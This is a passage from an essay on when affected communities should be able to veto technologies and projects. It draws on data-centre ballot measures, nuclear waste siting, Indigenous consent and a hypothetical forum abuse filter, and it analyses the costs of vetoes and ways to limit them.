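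In November 2019 the landlord told the tenants that it was dropping the plan. The agency had not ruled on the application, so nobody knows whether the objection would have succeeded. By then the dispute had been in the national press for months, and members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban facial recognition in federally funded housing. The tenants' right to object probably mattered most because it gave them time. If the landlord had been free to install the system within a week, the tenants would have had to fight to get it removed.

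The victory covered one complex, and Knickerbocker Village, a larger one in Manhattan, already had facial recognition at its doors. A 2021 New York City law requires landlords to get each tenant's consent before collecting their data through an electronic entry system. This protects tenants individually but gives them no collective right to refuse the system. The 130 objectors had no such right either, and their filing does not show what the other households wanted.

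### Data centres on the ballot

Technology companies are building very large data centres, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided local measures about them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports the fullest count, compiled by the election reference site Ballotpedia, in which voters chose the more restrictive side in 40 of 41 measures. They had done the same in all six local votes earlier in the year.

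Other totals differ mainly because of when people counted and what they included. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports 33 restrictive measures that had passed or were leading late on election night, when about a dozen places had not announced results. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a total of 45 from Fortune magazine. People counting also have to judge which ballot questions are about data centres. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, includes agreements with developers and rules requiring a public vote if they were written to stop a data centre.

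Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, writes that voters everywhere but Harwood, North Dakota, either banned data centres or halted all planned ones. Bonatesta's breakdown shows that many of the measures did less:

| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
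| Required a public vote on certain future projects | 2 |
| Applied zoning rules or required financial guarantees | 3 |
| Refused to open particular land to data centres | 5 |
| Rejected a village's terms for talks with a developer | 1 |
| Gave non-binding advice against data centres | 9 |

Seventeen of the 40 measures were bans of some kind. The three moratoria, all in Maine, expire unless the towns renew them. Nine results had no legal force.

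Even the word "ban" covers different measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists four Ohio towns that prohibited only data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five others that approved outright bans. Bonatesta counts three full bans in the state, probably because Ballotpedia treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

The two measures that require later votes are closest to a veto over individual projects. In Grove City, Ohio, any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day now needs voter approval. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a data centre on one former industrial site needs voter approval if it would cost more than $450 million. Unlike a ban, these rules let a developer return with an offer residents might like.

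Residents of Harwood, North Dakota, voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent review, a public hearing and written findings for large developments, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The vote was less favourable to data centres than the headlines suggested. The town had already rezoned 320 acres for a data centre in September 2025, and the measure would not have affected that project. The mayor, who opposed the measure, rejected the idea that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres.

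None of these votes controls what the computers are used for. The voters were worried mostly about electricity, water, noise and land. If a town bans data centres, its welfare office can still use a model that runs in another state, and the developer can build in another town. It is too soon after the election to say which projects have moved, and communities may lose some of their power to block them. Pandey and Saxena note that some jurisdictions have responded to fights over data centres by requiring more public input, while others have tried to remove local review.

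### Towns that could refuse nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years, and the usual plan is to bury it deep underground. If a town refuses to host the site, cancelling the project still leaves the government with the waste. The government must then find another site, change the town's mind, take away its power to refuse, or leave the waste where it is, and governments have tried all four.

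| Place | Who could refuse | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurajoki, Finland | Municipal council | Accepted in 2000, by 20 votes to 7 | Parliament approved the site in 2001 |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Municipal council | Accepted in 2020, by 38 votes to 7 | The government approved the site in 2022 |
| Cumbria, England | County council and two borough councils | County refused in 2013, by 7 votes to 3 | The government changed the rules and restarted the search |
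| Nidwalden, Switzerland | Voters of the canton | Refused in 1995 and 2002 | A new law removed the veto |
| Nevada, United States | The state, unless Congress disagreed | Refused in April 2002 | Congress overrode the refusal in July 2002 |

Finland gives its municipalities the strongest veto. Under its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government cannot approve a nuclear waste repository unless the local council agrees, and neither the government nor Parliament can overrule a refusal. The waste company Posiva studied four candidate sites in detail. Residents were more favourable in the two municipalities that already had nuclear power stations, and Posiva chose one of these, Eurajoki. The plant there provided jobs and tax revenue, and people were used to living beside it.

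Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, first looked for a repository site in places that had less experience of nuclear power. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, turned the company down in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and it left both. SKB then concentrated on areas with nuclear facilities, and in 2009 it chose Östhammar over Oskarshamn because of the rock. The nuclear industry had agreed to fund local development worth up to 2 billion kronor in Östhammar and Oskarshamn, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository, so it was hard to describe the money as a bribe for accepting the waste. Swedish law lets the government override a municipality in some circumstances, but the government did not need to use that power.

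Councils in Cumbria were deciding only whether to keep looking for a site. The borough of Copeland contains Sellafield, where most of Britain's most dangerous nuclear waste is stored, and its leaders voted 6 to 1 to continue. Neighbouring Allerdale agreed by 5 to 2. But the government had promised to continue only if the county also agreed, and the county's cabinet refused. In the Florida Keys, by contrast, the county wanted the mosquito trial and the neighbourhood chosen to host it did not. If every level of government must consent, any one of them can block a project, even one that is further from the site.

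After the refusal in Cumbria, the British government announced in 2014 that no single level of local government would be able to block a future search. By the end of 2021, groups in two parts of Copeland, a district of Cumbria, were again discussing a repository with the national waste agency.

Nidwalden's power came from cantonal law, which required its voters' consent for any use of the ground beneath a mountain called the Wellenberg. They rejected a repository in 1995 and an exploratory tunnel in 2002. Parliament then passed the Nuclear Energy Act of 2003, which gives the decision to the federal government and Parliament, subject to a national referendum if enough citizens ask for one. In 2022 the waste company Nagra proposed a different site, near the German border. If a referendum is held, residents there will be a tiny part of the Swiss electorate, and their German neighbours will have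 no vote.

The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed residents near the Wellenberg in 1993, when the area was a candidate for the repository. About 51% said they would accept it in their community, but this fell to about 25% when the interviewers added an offer of compensation. Some people apparently saw hosting the waste as a civic duty until they were offered money for it. Interview answers aren't binding, but the drop is large, and it suggests that a developer cannot always buy the consent of a community that has a veto.

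Nevada's veto was the weakest. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 let a state object to a repository, but a majority in each house of Congress could overrule it. In 1987 Congress told the government to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The governor formally objected in April 2002. The House of Representatives overrode him by 306 votes to 117 and the Senate by 60 to 39.

Nevada still does not have the waste. The state kept fighting the project in court and denied it water, and one of its senators, Harry Reid, became Senate majority leader in 2007. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application, and Congress stopped funding the work soon afterwards. By contrast, Finland approved construction in 2015 at a site whose council could have refused.

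Comparing Finland and Nevada shows that an override can remove a veto without removing the opposition behind it. The comparison doesn't establish that a strong veto gets repositories built faster, because the places differed in other ways. Finland's candidates included places that depended on nuclear power, whereas Nevada had no commercial reactors and its people had bitter memories of nuclear weapons tests.

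### When a refusal moves a project and when it ends it

Communities that could block a project have often let it go ahead. Oakland's council has approved several surveillance tools, two councils have accepted nuclear waste, and Wikipedia's editors have allowed a vandalism classifier to run for 16 years. When communities approved a project, they usually got something they wanted, such as rules on use or control over how the tool worked.

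Where a community did refuse, the effect depended on whether the project could go somewhere else. Suppose a waste company may ask 20 towns, each of which has a 10% chance of accepting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%,

although 90% of towns would refuse. The company needs only one host, so it can respect every refusal and still probably build its repository. Sweden's search worked roughly like this, but it took 27 years from the first referendum to the government's approval.

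The calculation fails if towns refuse for the same reasons at the same time. American voters rejected data centres in places as different as Maine and Kansas, so a developer that lost one vote in November 2026 could not assume the next town would decide independently. The calculation also fails when only one community can host the project. Atlantic Plaza Towers had one set of tenants, and the forum has one set of gay and transgender members. If those members veto the filter, the company has no other group for it to protect. The company could still change the proposal, perhaps to a tool that sorts reports for the moderators, and ask again.

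For this reason, the nuclear record is more useful for understanding bargaining than software. It shows that people with a real veto can say yes and that companies behave differently when they need consent, but not that someone else would accept a classifier after the people it classifies had refused it.

### How the cases reached the record

These cases are not a fair sample of what communities do when they can block a project. People remember the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers because they won and the press covered their campaign. Tenants elsewhere may have accepted a new entry system or objected without anyone noticing. Wikipedia's editors have not strongly protested most of the Foundation's software changes, and those changes do not become case studies.

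The ballots are the clearest example of the problem. Mahoney reports that more than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives rather than elected officials. Opponents of a data centre have a reason to collect signatures, while people who are content with one usually do nothing. For example, suppose data centres were proposed in 1,000 towns and a majority opposed them in 300. If 40 of those 300 towns held a vote, and only one of the other 700 did, the result would be 40 to 1 against data centres, although most towns would have accepted one.

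Polls suggest that the real opposition is broader than in that example. Trapnell cites one in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and Whalen cites a national one in which only 11% of Americans would support an AI data centre in their own community. However, the 41 results reflect fewer than 41 separate judgments, because four of them came from Wilmington, Ohio, where residents voted on four parcels of land for a single $6 billion project.

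A count of ballots leaves out places where opponents never got a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, submitted about 2,800 signatures when they needed about 5,000. In Independence, also in Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed a disputed ordinance instead of sending it to the voters, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

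Developers also choose which communities to ask. Posiva and SKB ended up in municipalities that already had nuclear reactors, so those two acceptances are weak evidence of what an average town would have done. A company that expects a refusal may never propose a project, so a veto can stop a project without being used. Unmade proposals and quietly accepted ones both leave little record, so nobody can calculate how often a veto stops a project.

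## What does a veto cost, and can it be limited?

Some projects that a veto stops would have done more good than harm. If the forum's members could block any filter, they could block one that would have spared many of them daily abuse. Critics also argue that almost nothing gets built when several groups hold vetoes, that a veto holder can demand payment for approval, and that a blocked project goes somewhere else. These objections are serious, but they apply much more strongly to some kinds of veto than to others.

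### Leaving things as they are can also do harm

A veto can only prevent change, so it favours people who are comfortable with the present arrangements. On the forum, gay and transgender members currently read abuse until a moderator gets to it. Their experience is common. In a survey of 4,443 adults published by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), 90% of LGBTQ+ people had come across hateful content online in the past year, compared with 77% of all adult internet users. Among LGBTQ+ adults, 78% had seen homophobic content, compared with 47% of other people.

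Many targets of abuse want platforms to do more. Hakami, Shafin and colleagues (2025), in *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms*, surveyed 230 students in the United States, 116 of whom had experienced online abuse. Of those 116, 78 wanted platforms to suspend abusers, 51 wanted them to remove abusive content and 45 wanted them to label it. The researchers also interviewed 15 students, many of whom wanted platforms to detect abuse automatically, so that victims would not have to report and prove it. One liked the idea of deleting messages "even before the recipient reads them". Doing nothing also does harm. Of the 19 survey respondents who had suffered the most serious abuse, 11 stopped using the platform where it happened. Three-quarters of those surveyed were men, so the results are only a rough guide to what the forum's members would want.

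The classic analysis of this problem is James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, the two economists imagine someone choosing a voting rule before she knows which side of future votes she will be on. Under majority rule, she may lose a vote and be harmed by the result. Only unanimity removes that risk, because she can always refuse. But reaching agreement takes time and bargaining, and it takes much more of both as the rule approaches unanimity. She should therefore choose the rule that minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and bargaining, which will often require less than everyone's consent. Buchanan and Tullock also count the harm from failing to act. If householders and a factory can't agree on who pays to clean up its chimney, the householders go on breathing the smoke.

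Rae (1975) goes further in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, arguing that a universal right of consent is impossible. Suppose one forum member would refuse to live with the filter and another would refuse to live without it. The forum must either have a filter or not, so one of them will live under an arrangement she has refused. A rule that requires consent only for changes hides this problem, because no one has to consent to the status quo. Rae points out that such a rule would let a man keep his twenty-seventh fur coat when someone else's sick child needed food.

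The best reply depends on who bears the two kinds of harm. On the forum, the people who would lose posts to a bad filter are mostly the same people who suffer the abuse. They can weigh one harm against the other better than the company can, and if they choose to put up with more abuse, they are not sacrificing another group. The reply is weaker when the harms fall on different people. For example, neighbours who block a hostel keep their street as it was, but homeless people have to stay outside.

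Even on the forum, the reply is incomplete, because members who lose the vote would still go without the protection they wanted. But a community can refuse one filter and still want protection from abuse. GLAAD's *2026 Social Media Safety Index* (2026) criticises platforms both for leaving hatred of LGBTQ people unchecked and for suppressing LGBTQ accounts. According to The Advocate, the group wants platforms to invest in trained human moderators instead of relying mainly on AI. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of disabled people's experience of moderation tools, reports a fear that AI filters would wrongly hide posts about disability.

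People who want a filter may want one that works differently from the company's. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had been targets of hate speech to help design an Instagram tool that would filter only what its user saw. In three rounds of surveys, the activists suggested features, rated them and then divided a fixed number of points among them. For comments, they gave the most points to choosing what happens to detected hate speech, such as deleting it, blurring it or putting it in a folder to review later. The ability to reverse the filter's decisions came third. These results show that people can want protection and still have good reason to reject a filter that hides posts from everyone and can't be reversed. They don't show how many of the activists would have preferred something other than this tool, because the researchers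 didn't ask whether it should be built.

But a veto holder cannot order the company to build the better tool. If the members block the filter and the company does nothing, the objection applies to them. A veto is therefore safer where the builder has a duty to deal with the problem another way.

### How many vetoes can a project survive?

A system often affects several groups, and each may have an equally good claim to a veto. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all of them approve is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, with ten groups, and 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, with twenty. Together the groups would block most proposals, even though each one approves 90% of them.

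This calculation assumes that groups object independently, but they often object to the same proposals for the same reasons. Suppose that 80% of proposals are fairly harmless, and each group has a 2% chance of objecting to them. The other 20% are controversial, and each group has a 42% chance of objecting. A group still objects to 10% of proposals on average. But now all ten groups approve about 65% of the proposals, and all twenty approve about 53%. The vetoes also fall more heavily on the controversial proposals, hardly any of which survive.

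Still, a third of proposals is a lot to lose, and a single unusual objection would block some of them. One remedy is to require more than one group to object. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe a "20 per cent protest rule" that some American towns used when an owner wanted an exception from the zoning rules. Blocking the exception took a fifth of the nearby property owners, not just one.

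| Rule | Ten groups | Twenty groups |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group can block | 35% approved | 12% approved |
| A fifth of the groups can block | 74% approved | 87% approved |

These figures assume that each group has an independent 10% chance of objecting. The protest rule lets far more proposals through, but it treats the groups as equally affected when they may not be. If a filter would badly hurt transgender members and barely affect the other nine groups, the transgender members would need another group to join their objection. It would be better to give a veto only to the groups that face serious harm. For most proposals, one or two groups would then hold a veto instead of ten.

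### Paying for approval

A veto is worth money to its holder, even if the project does the holder no harm. Suppose a filter would save a company $100,000 a year, and ten groups must all approve it. Each group would accept $5,000 a year, so the company could pay all ten and still come out ahead. But each group knows that the company saves nothing without its approval. If each asks for $15,000 a year, the total is $150,000 and the company abandons the filter.

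Buchanan and Tullock explain why this gets worse as groups are added. When only two parties bargain, each knows it could lose the whole deal by holding out. With three or more, someone else may block the deal even if one party gives way, so each has less reason to give way. Buchanan and Tullock think the protest rule helps, because an owner who holds out for more money may not find enough neighbours to join her. The company can then settle with the others and leave her with nothing.

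A demand for payment isn't always extortion, though. If the filter would cost a group $20,000 in lost posts and wasted time, a demand for $20,000 only asks the company to pay for the damage. Buchanan and Tullock consider this an advantage of unanimity. A project that can't pay for the harm it does, even when bargaining costs nothing, probably isn't worth building. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a group is claiming damages or trying to take the whole profit, because both demands sound the same in a negotiation.

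A rule can separate them to some extent by requiring the veto holder to name a harm and letting someone else check whether it is real. It can also require that any money go to everyone affected, not to the representatives who cast the vote. The forum could more simply ban payment and let members bargain only over the filter's design. This would rule out some good deals, but nobody would have a reason to invent an objection.

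### When the project goes somewhere else

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, describe how restraint can fail when only some institutions practise it. A university that turns down military funding bears the cost, and a less restrained competitor gets the money. They illustrate this with a small model in which each institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, and receives

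*β*(1 − *r*)*r̄* + *γr* − *κr*².

Here *r̄* is the average restraint of its competitors. The first term is the advantage from taking military work, which grows as competitors turn down more of it. The second is the reputation an institution gains from restraint, and the third is the loss from restraint. The institution does best when *r* = (*γ* − *βr̄*) ÷ 2*κ*. If all institutions choose the same level of restraint, *r* = *γ* ÷ (2*κ* + *β*). With the paper's values of 0.8 for *β*, 0.3 for *γ* and 0.6 for *κ*, every institution chooses very little restraint, at 0.15.

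The model represents the problem fairly but gives no evidence that a binding veto would solve it. Under a veto, it sets every institution's restraint at the level the rule demands. It therefore assumes that nobody will do what the objection predicts, which is to evade the rule by moving the work to a company or country without one.

Whether it matters that a vetoed project moves elsewhere depends on what the veto is for. Many towns that refused nuclear waste or data centres wanted only to keep them out, and a veto does that wherever the project goes next. A group that thinks nobody should build a system gains much less if the project moves to another city, and the move could make things worse if that city has poorer people and weaker rules.

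The company can't move the forum's filter in this way, because the forum has only one set of members. The firm that makes the classifier can sell it to another forum, whose members can decide for themselves if they also have a veto. If they don't, that is a reason to give them one, not to take the veto away from the people who have it.

### A simple test of whether a veto pays

A rough calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Let *h* be the share of proposals that are harmful on balance. The veto blocks a harmful proposal with probability *s* and a good one with probability *f*. A harmful proposal does harm *H* if it goes ahead, and a good one brings benefit *B*. Compared with having no veto, the veto pays when

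*h* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *h*) × *f* × *B*.

The left side is the harm avoided per proposal, and the right side is the benefit lost. Here are two invented cases:

| | Veto holders judge well | Veto holders judge badly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful proposals, *h* | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of blocking a harmful one, *s* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of blocking a good one, *f* | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Harm, *H* | 10 | 10 |
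| Benefit, *B* | 5 | 10 |
| Harm avoided per proposal | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Benefit lost per proposal | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Does the veto pay? | Yes | No |

In both cases the veto stops 80% of harmful proposals, so a high success rate against bad projects does not settle the matter. It helps to divide both sides by *f* and rearrange:

*s* ÷ *f* > [(1 − *h*) × *B*] ÷ [*h* × *H*].

The veto must be more likely to block a harmful proposal than a good one, by a factor that depends on how common each kind is and how much harm or good it would do. In the first case, the required factor is about 1.2 and the actual factor is 4. In the second, the required factor is 9 and the actual factor is only 1.6.

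This is the best argument for limiting a veto instead of abolishing it. Suppose that in the second case a limit cuts *f* from 0.5 to 0.05 and *s* from 0.8 to 0.6. The veto stops fewer harmful projects, but it avoids 0.6 of harm and loses 0.45 of benefit, so it does more good than harm. A limit that reduced both chances by the same proportion would not change whether the veto does more good than harm.

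The calculation can also account for the objection that blocked projects may move elsewhere. In the first case, if three-quarters of the blocked harmful projects went ahead in another place, the harm avoided would fall from 2.4 to 0.6. If that happened and the blocked good projects were not built anywhere, the veto would no longer be a net benefit to the world as a whole, though it would still benefit the community that used it.

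The formula counts harm to a hundred people and harm to one person in the same units, so it can't show that a small benefit to many came with terrible harm to a few. It also ignores rights. If a group has authority over its own land, as many Indigenous peoples do, its refusal counts even when the project would do more good than harm. Finally, the formula leaves out the time decisions take and the projects that builders improve or never propose because they fear a veto.

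Its inputs are also hard to find, because someone has to sort proposals into harmful and good ones, and people disagree about which are which. Even after Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, two accounts differed on whether it did better than the caseworkers. Nobody has measured *s* and *f* for vetoes over software, because there have been so few such vetoes.

### Ways of limiting a veto

#### Stated grounds

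The most direct way to stop a veto from blocking good projects is to require its holder to give a reason. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered a useful standard in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he argued that an act is wrong if any principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To see whether a rejection is reasonable, we compare how much the principle would burden the person who rejects it with how much the alternatives would burden other people. Scanlon compares people one at a time, so small benefits to many people don't add up to a reason for imposing a grave burden on one.

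Scanlon was writing about moral principles, but the comparison also applies to software. Suppose a filter often hides a forum member's requests for help. She can reasonably reject it if the main benefit to everyone else is slightly more pleasant threads, no matter how many people benefit. But her rejection may not be reasonable if only this filter would stop the threats that have driven another member off the forum.

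If the holder of a veto must give reasons, somebody else must decide whether those reasons are good enough, and part of the power moves to that person. A list of permitted reasons can also exclude the objections people most want to make. If discrimination had been the only permitted ground, Amsterdam's Participation Council could not have acted on its complaint that the city was processing everyone's data to catch a few people. The list should therefore include the objection that a system is out of proportion to its purpose.

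#### Time limits

A deadline for the decision, like the 90 days Oakland gives its privacy commission, stops a group from blocking a project by never answering. But a builder can publish hundreds of pages and wait for the deadline to pass, so the period should start only when people have information they can understand.

Approval can also expire. Mushkani recommends that contracts for city AI systems include re-commissioning and sunset clauses, which require a new decision for a system to continue. This partly answers the complaint that vetoes protect the status quo. A filter approved for one year becomes part of the status quo, but it ends unless people renew it. Rae describes an older version, the economist Knut Wicksell's plan for taxation, under which a state would need unanimous agreement to continue its spending as well as to increase it.

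A refusal can expire in the same way. If the forum's members turn down a filter, the company might be free to ask again after a year, when the technology or the members' opinions may have changed. But if it could ask every month, its paid staff could wear down the volunteers until they gave in.

#### Appeals and overrides

An appeal tests whether the veto holder followed the rules, for instance by giving a permitted reason and holding a fair vote. An override sets a veto aside even when the holder followed the rules, so it can leave the veto with very little force. Congress overrode Nevada's refusal of nuclear waste by an ordinary majority in each house, the same majority it needs to pass an ordinary law. The veto would be stronger if an override required a larger majority, or if the builder had to prove that it had no reasonable alternative.

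#### Power only for those who face concentrated harm

A group that bears much more of the harm than others has a stronger claim to a veto than a group that shares the harm with everyone. Restricting vetoes to such groups means fewer people hold one, which makes deadlock and demands for payment less likely. Effects that everyone shares can be left to ordinary voting. It is hard to decide in advance how concentrated the harm must be, because the builder usually has the data and would prefer a high threshold.

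### Is free, prior and informed consent a veto?

International law on Indigenous peoples has worked on these problems for longer than computing has. In September 2007 the United Nations (2007) adopted its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which repeatedly refers to their "free, prior and informed consent". "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means with enough understandable information. The strength of the requirement varies with the subject:

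| Article | Subject | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Moving people off their land | Obtain consent before any relocation |
| 29 | Hazardous materials on their land | Ensure that nobody stores or dumps any there without consent |
| 19 | Laws and administrative measures that may affect them | Consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent |
| 32 | Projects affecting their land or resources | Consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent |
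| 30 | Military activities on their land | Show a relevant public interest, or have their agreement or request |

Articles 10 and 29 clearly describe a veto, because the state may not go ahead if consent is refused. Articles 19 and 32 are less clear. A state could argue that it did its duty by consulting in order to obtain consent, even though it failed to obtain it. Indigenous peoples can reply that a state that plans to ignore a refusal is not seeking consent in good faith.

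Canada at first withheld its endorsement of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and Global CSR Monitor's *Free, Prior and Informed Consent of Indigenous Peoples* reports that the government worried article 32 could give Aboriginal peoples a veto. By contrast, the Indigenous Environmental Network's *Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)* says that companies must accept that some projects will not proceed, and that "only Indigenous communities have the right to a project veto". Joffe, in *"Veto" and "Consent"*, argues that the two words differ significantly in meaning.

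In *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples argues that debating the word "veto" distracts from the purpose of consent and undermines its legitimacy. But it still says the state needs a people's consent when a project is likely to have a significant, direct impact on their lives, land or resources. It calls this a "sliding scale", on which a people's right to take part grows with what is at stake for them. It also says they should have a major role in judging the size of the impact, so the state can't avoid the requirement by declaring the impact small.

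A state that goes ahead after a refusal enters what the Expert Mechanism calls a "legal grey area". It must prove that its decision is necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and that it serves the human rights of society as a whole. The study quotes James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur, who says that commercial profit or government revenue is never a sufficient reason. Indigenous peoples should also be able to challenge the decision in court.

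Canada's Supreme Court set out a similar test in 2014, in a case brought by the Tsilhqot'in Nation. Once a court has recognised a people's title to land, the government needs their consent to use it. The government can override a refusal only if it has consulted them properly and is pursuing a compelling aim that takes account of their interests as well as the public's. The intrusion must be necessary and proportionate, and it must not deprive future generations of the benefit of the land.

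In practice, consent under the declaration is often a limited veto that is meant to be hard to override. How hard it is depends on the country. The declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, although the Expert Mechanism argues that the right rests on treaties that do bind states. Participation can also work against the people who take part. In a case about a herder named Jovsset Ánte Sara, Norway's Supreme Court counted the Saami Parliament's involvement in the state's favour, although the parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism warns that such rulings could discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part. A forum that cites members' attendance at a workshop as evidence of their support gives them the same reason not to attend.

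The forum's members can't simply claim the same right. Free, prior and informed consent rests on self-determination, which belongs to peoples with their own institutions and usually their own land. The Expert Mechanism also treats consent as a collective right that no individual can exercise. But two features of this right would work well for software. The strength of the veto depends on how much harm a group faces, and a builder that wants to override a refusal has to prove its case.

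### A proposed veto over military uses of AI research

Sahoo and colleagues propose binding vetoes for AI research. They argue that universities and companies produce plenty of ethics statements and risk assessments, but that nobody who writes them has the authority to stop a harmful use. Committees could block the transfer or deployment of research when they see a credible risk of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law. The rules would define these triggers in advance, allow appeals, and protect objectors from retaliation.

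Existing organisations could impose the restrictions without a new treaty. Universities could write them into their licences, and funders could make a veto committee a condition of their grants. Conferences could ask researchers to disclose military uses, and websites that distribute models could limit who may deploy them. The more of these organisations take part, the harder it becomes to move a project to one that doesn't.

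The paper's best precedent is the institutional review board, the committee that must approve medical research on human subjects at American institutions with federal funding. These boards can stop a study before it begins, and researchers can't overrule them. But they protect only the people who take part in a study and have no authority over how others use the results. Sahoo and colleagues admit this limit. It matters a great deal here because most people affected by a surveillance system were never subjects in the research behind it.

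The proposal is less clear about the veto's limits. It says the veto should cover transfer and deployment, not inquiry or publication. Yet its sample condition for grants would send some research to a committee before publication, and elsewhere it suggests delaying publication while someone assesses the risks. Researchers who might accept a limit on selling a face recognition model to an army could reasonably object to a committee deciding what they may publish.

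It is also unclear how much power affected communities would have. Sahoo and colleagues say these communities should hold the veto directly, but the sample committee needs only two community representatives, alongside two academics and one specialist in ethics or policy. If the committee decides by majority vote, the other three members can outvote the community representatives, which is placation on Arnstein's ladder. A rule that let either representative refer a project for outside review would give communities more power without letting one person stop a project permanently.

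The paper has no evidence yet on how such committees would behave and calls for studies of real decisions. It acknowledges that hostile groups could capture the committees. Its triggers are a strength, though, because a committee that can act only on military use, surveillance or illegality will block far fewer harmless projects than one that can act on any ground.

### A limited veto over the forum's filter

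The forum could combine these limits in a rule of its own:

1. The company publishes a description of the filter and tests it on old posts without hiding anything.
2. If the filter would remove a minority's harmless posts at more than twice the rate of everyone else's, a panel of 100 randomly chosen members of that minority may veto it.
3. The panel has 60 days. A veto needs 60 votes and a written reason, which can be that the filter would do the group serious harm or that a milder system would work nearly as well.
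4. The company may appeal to three independent reviewers, but it has to prove that the reason is wrong or that the need for the filter outweighs it.
5. Both refusals and approvals last for a year. Nobody may pay the panel's members for their votes.

The 60-vote requirement protects against both a narrow majority and sabotage. Suppose 18 of the panel's 100 members are impostors who want to wreck the filter, and the other 82 split evenly. The filter's opponents then have 59 votes, one too few for a veto.

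The rule could apply, for example, to a forum with a million posts a year, of which 10,000 are abusive. In the test, the filter wrongly removes 10% of the minority's harmless posts and 2% of everyone else's, so the minority gets its panel. The company explains how much abuse the filter would catch, an advocacy group argues against it, and members who want it argue for it. On day 50 the panel votes 64 to 36 to refuse the filter, because moderators could check the classifier's results before any post is removed.

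The company appeals, and the reviewers compare the two systems:

| System | Abusive posts removed before their targets see them | Minority's harmless posts wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| The filter hides posts automatically | 8,000 | 4,950 |
| Moderators check flagged posts first | 6,000 | 200 |

Automatic hiding would stop 2,000 more abusive posts but would also hide 4,750 more harmless ones. A death threat does more damage than a missing joke, so the reviewers can't settle the appeal by subtracting one number from the other. They find that 100 of the 2,000 abusive posts are explicit threats of violence and most of the rest are insults. They conclude that the threats might justify automatic hiding but the insults don't, so the veto stands.

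The reviewers cannot design a replacement, but the company can learn from their reasons what would probably pass. It returns with a filter that automatically hides only explicit threats and sends everything else to moderators. Members can also hide other flagged posts from their own view and look at them later, much as the activists in the study by Luther and colleagues wanted. In a new test, the minority's false positive rate is no longer twice everyone else's. The panel cannot veto this version, and the company may launch it.

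Some abuse will still get through, so the company could also warn people before they post. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation of such prompts on Twitter, in which people deleted 9% of the tweets that triggered a prompt and revised another 22%. The paper's own workshops, with 18 people including moderators and experts on online hate, suggest that prompts would do little to stop determined abusers, some of whom might treat getting a higher toxicity score as a game.

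The law also limits what the panel can veto. Ofcom notes that regulated services in Britain must have systems to protect users from illegal hate. A members' vote could not release the forum from that duty, though it could affect how the forum meets it.

The rule's main weakness is that members lose their veto once the concentrated harm ends, even if they still object to the system. Suppose that the following year the company improves its original filter until it wrongly removes 2% of everyone's harmless posts, including the minority's. Members no longer bear the kind of concentrated harm the rule measures, so they get no panel. The member who thinks a person should read every post before it is removed objects as strongly as before, and she can still complain, but she can no longer help block the filter. The forum could widen the trigger to cover any system that removes posts without human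 review. That would restore her veto, but it would also let the panel block a filter that most members, and perhaps many of the minority, would be glad to have.
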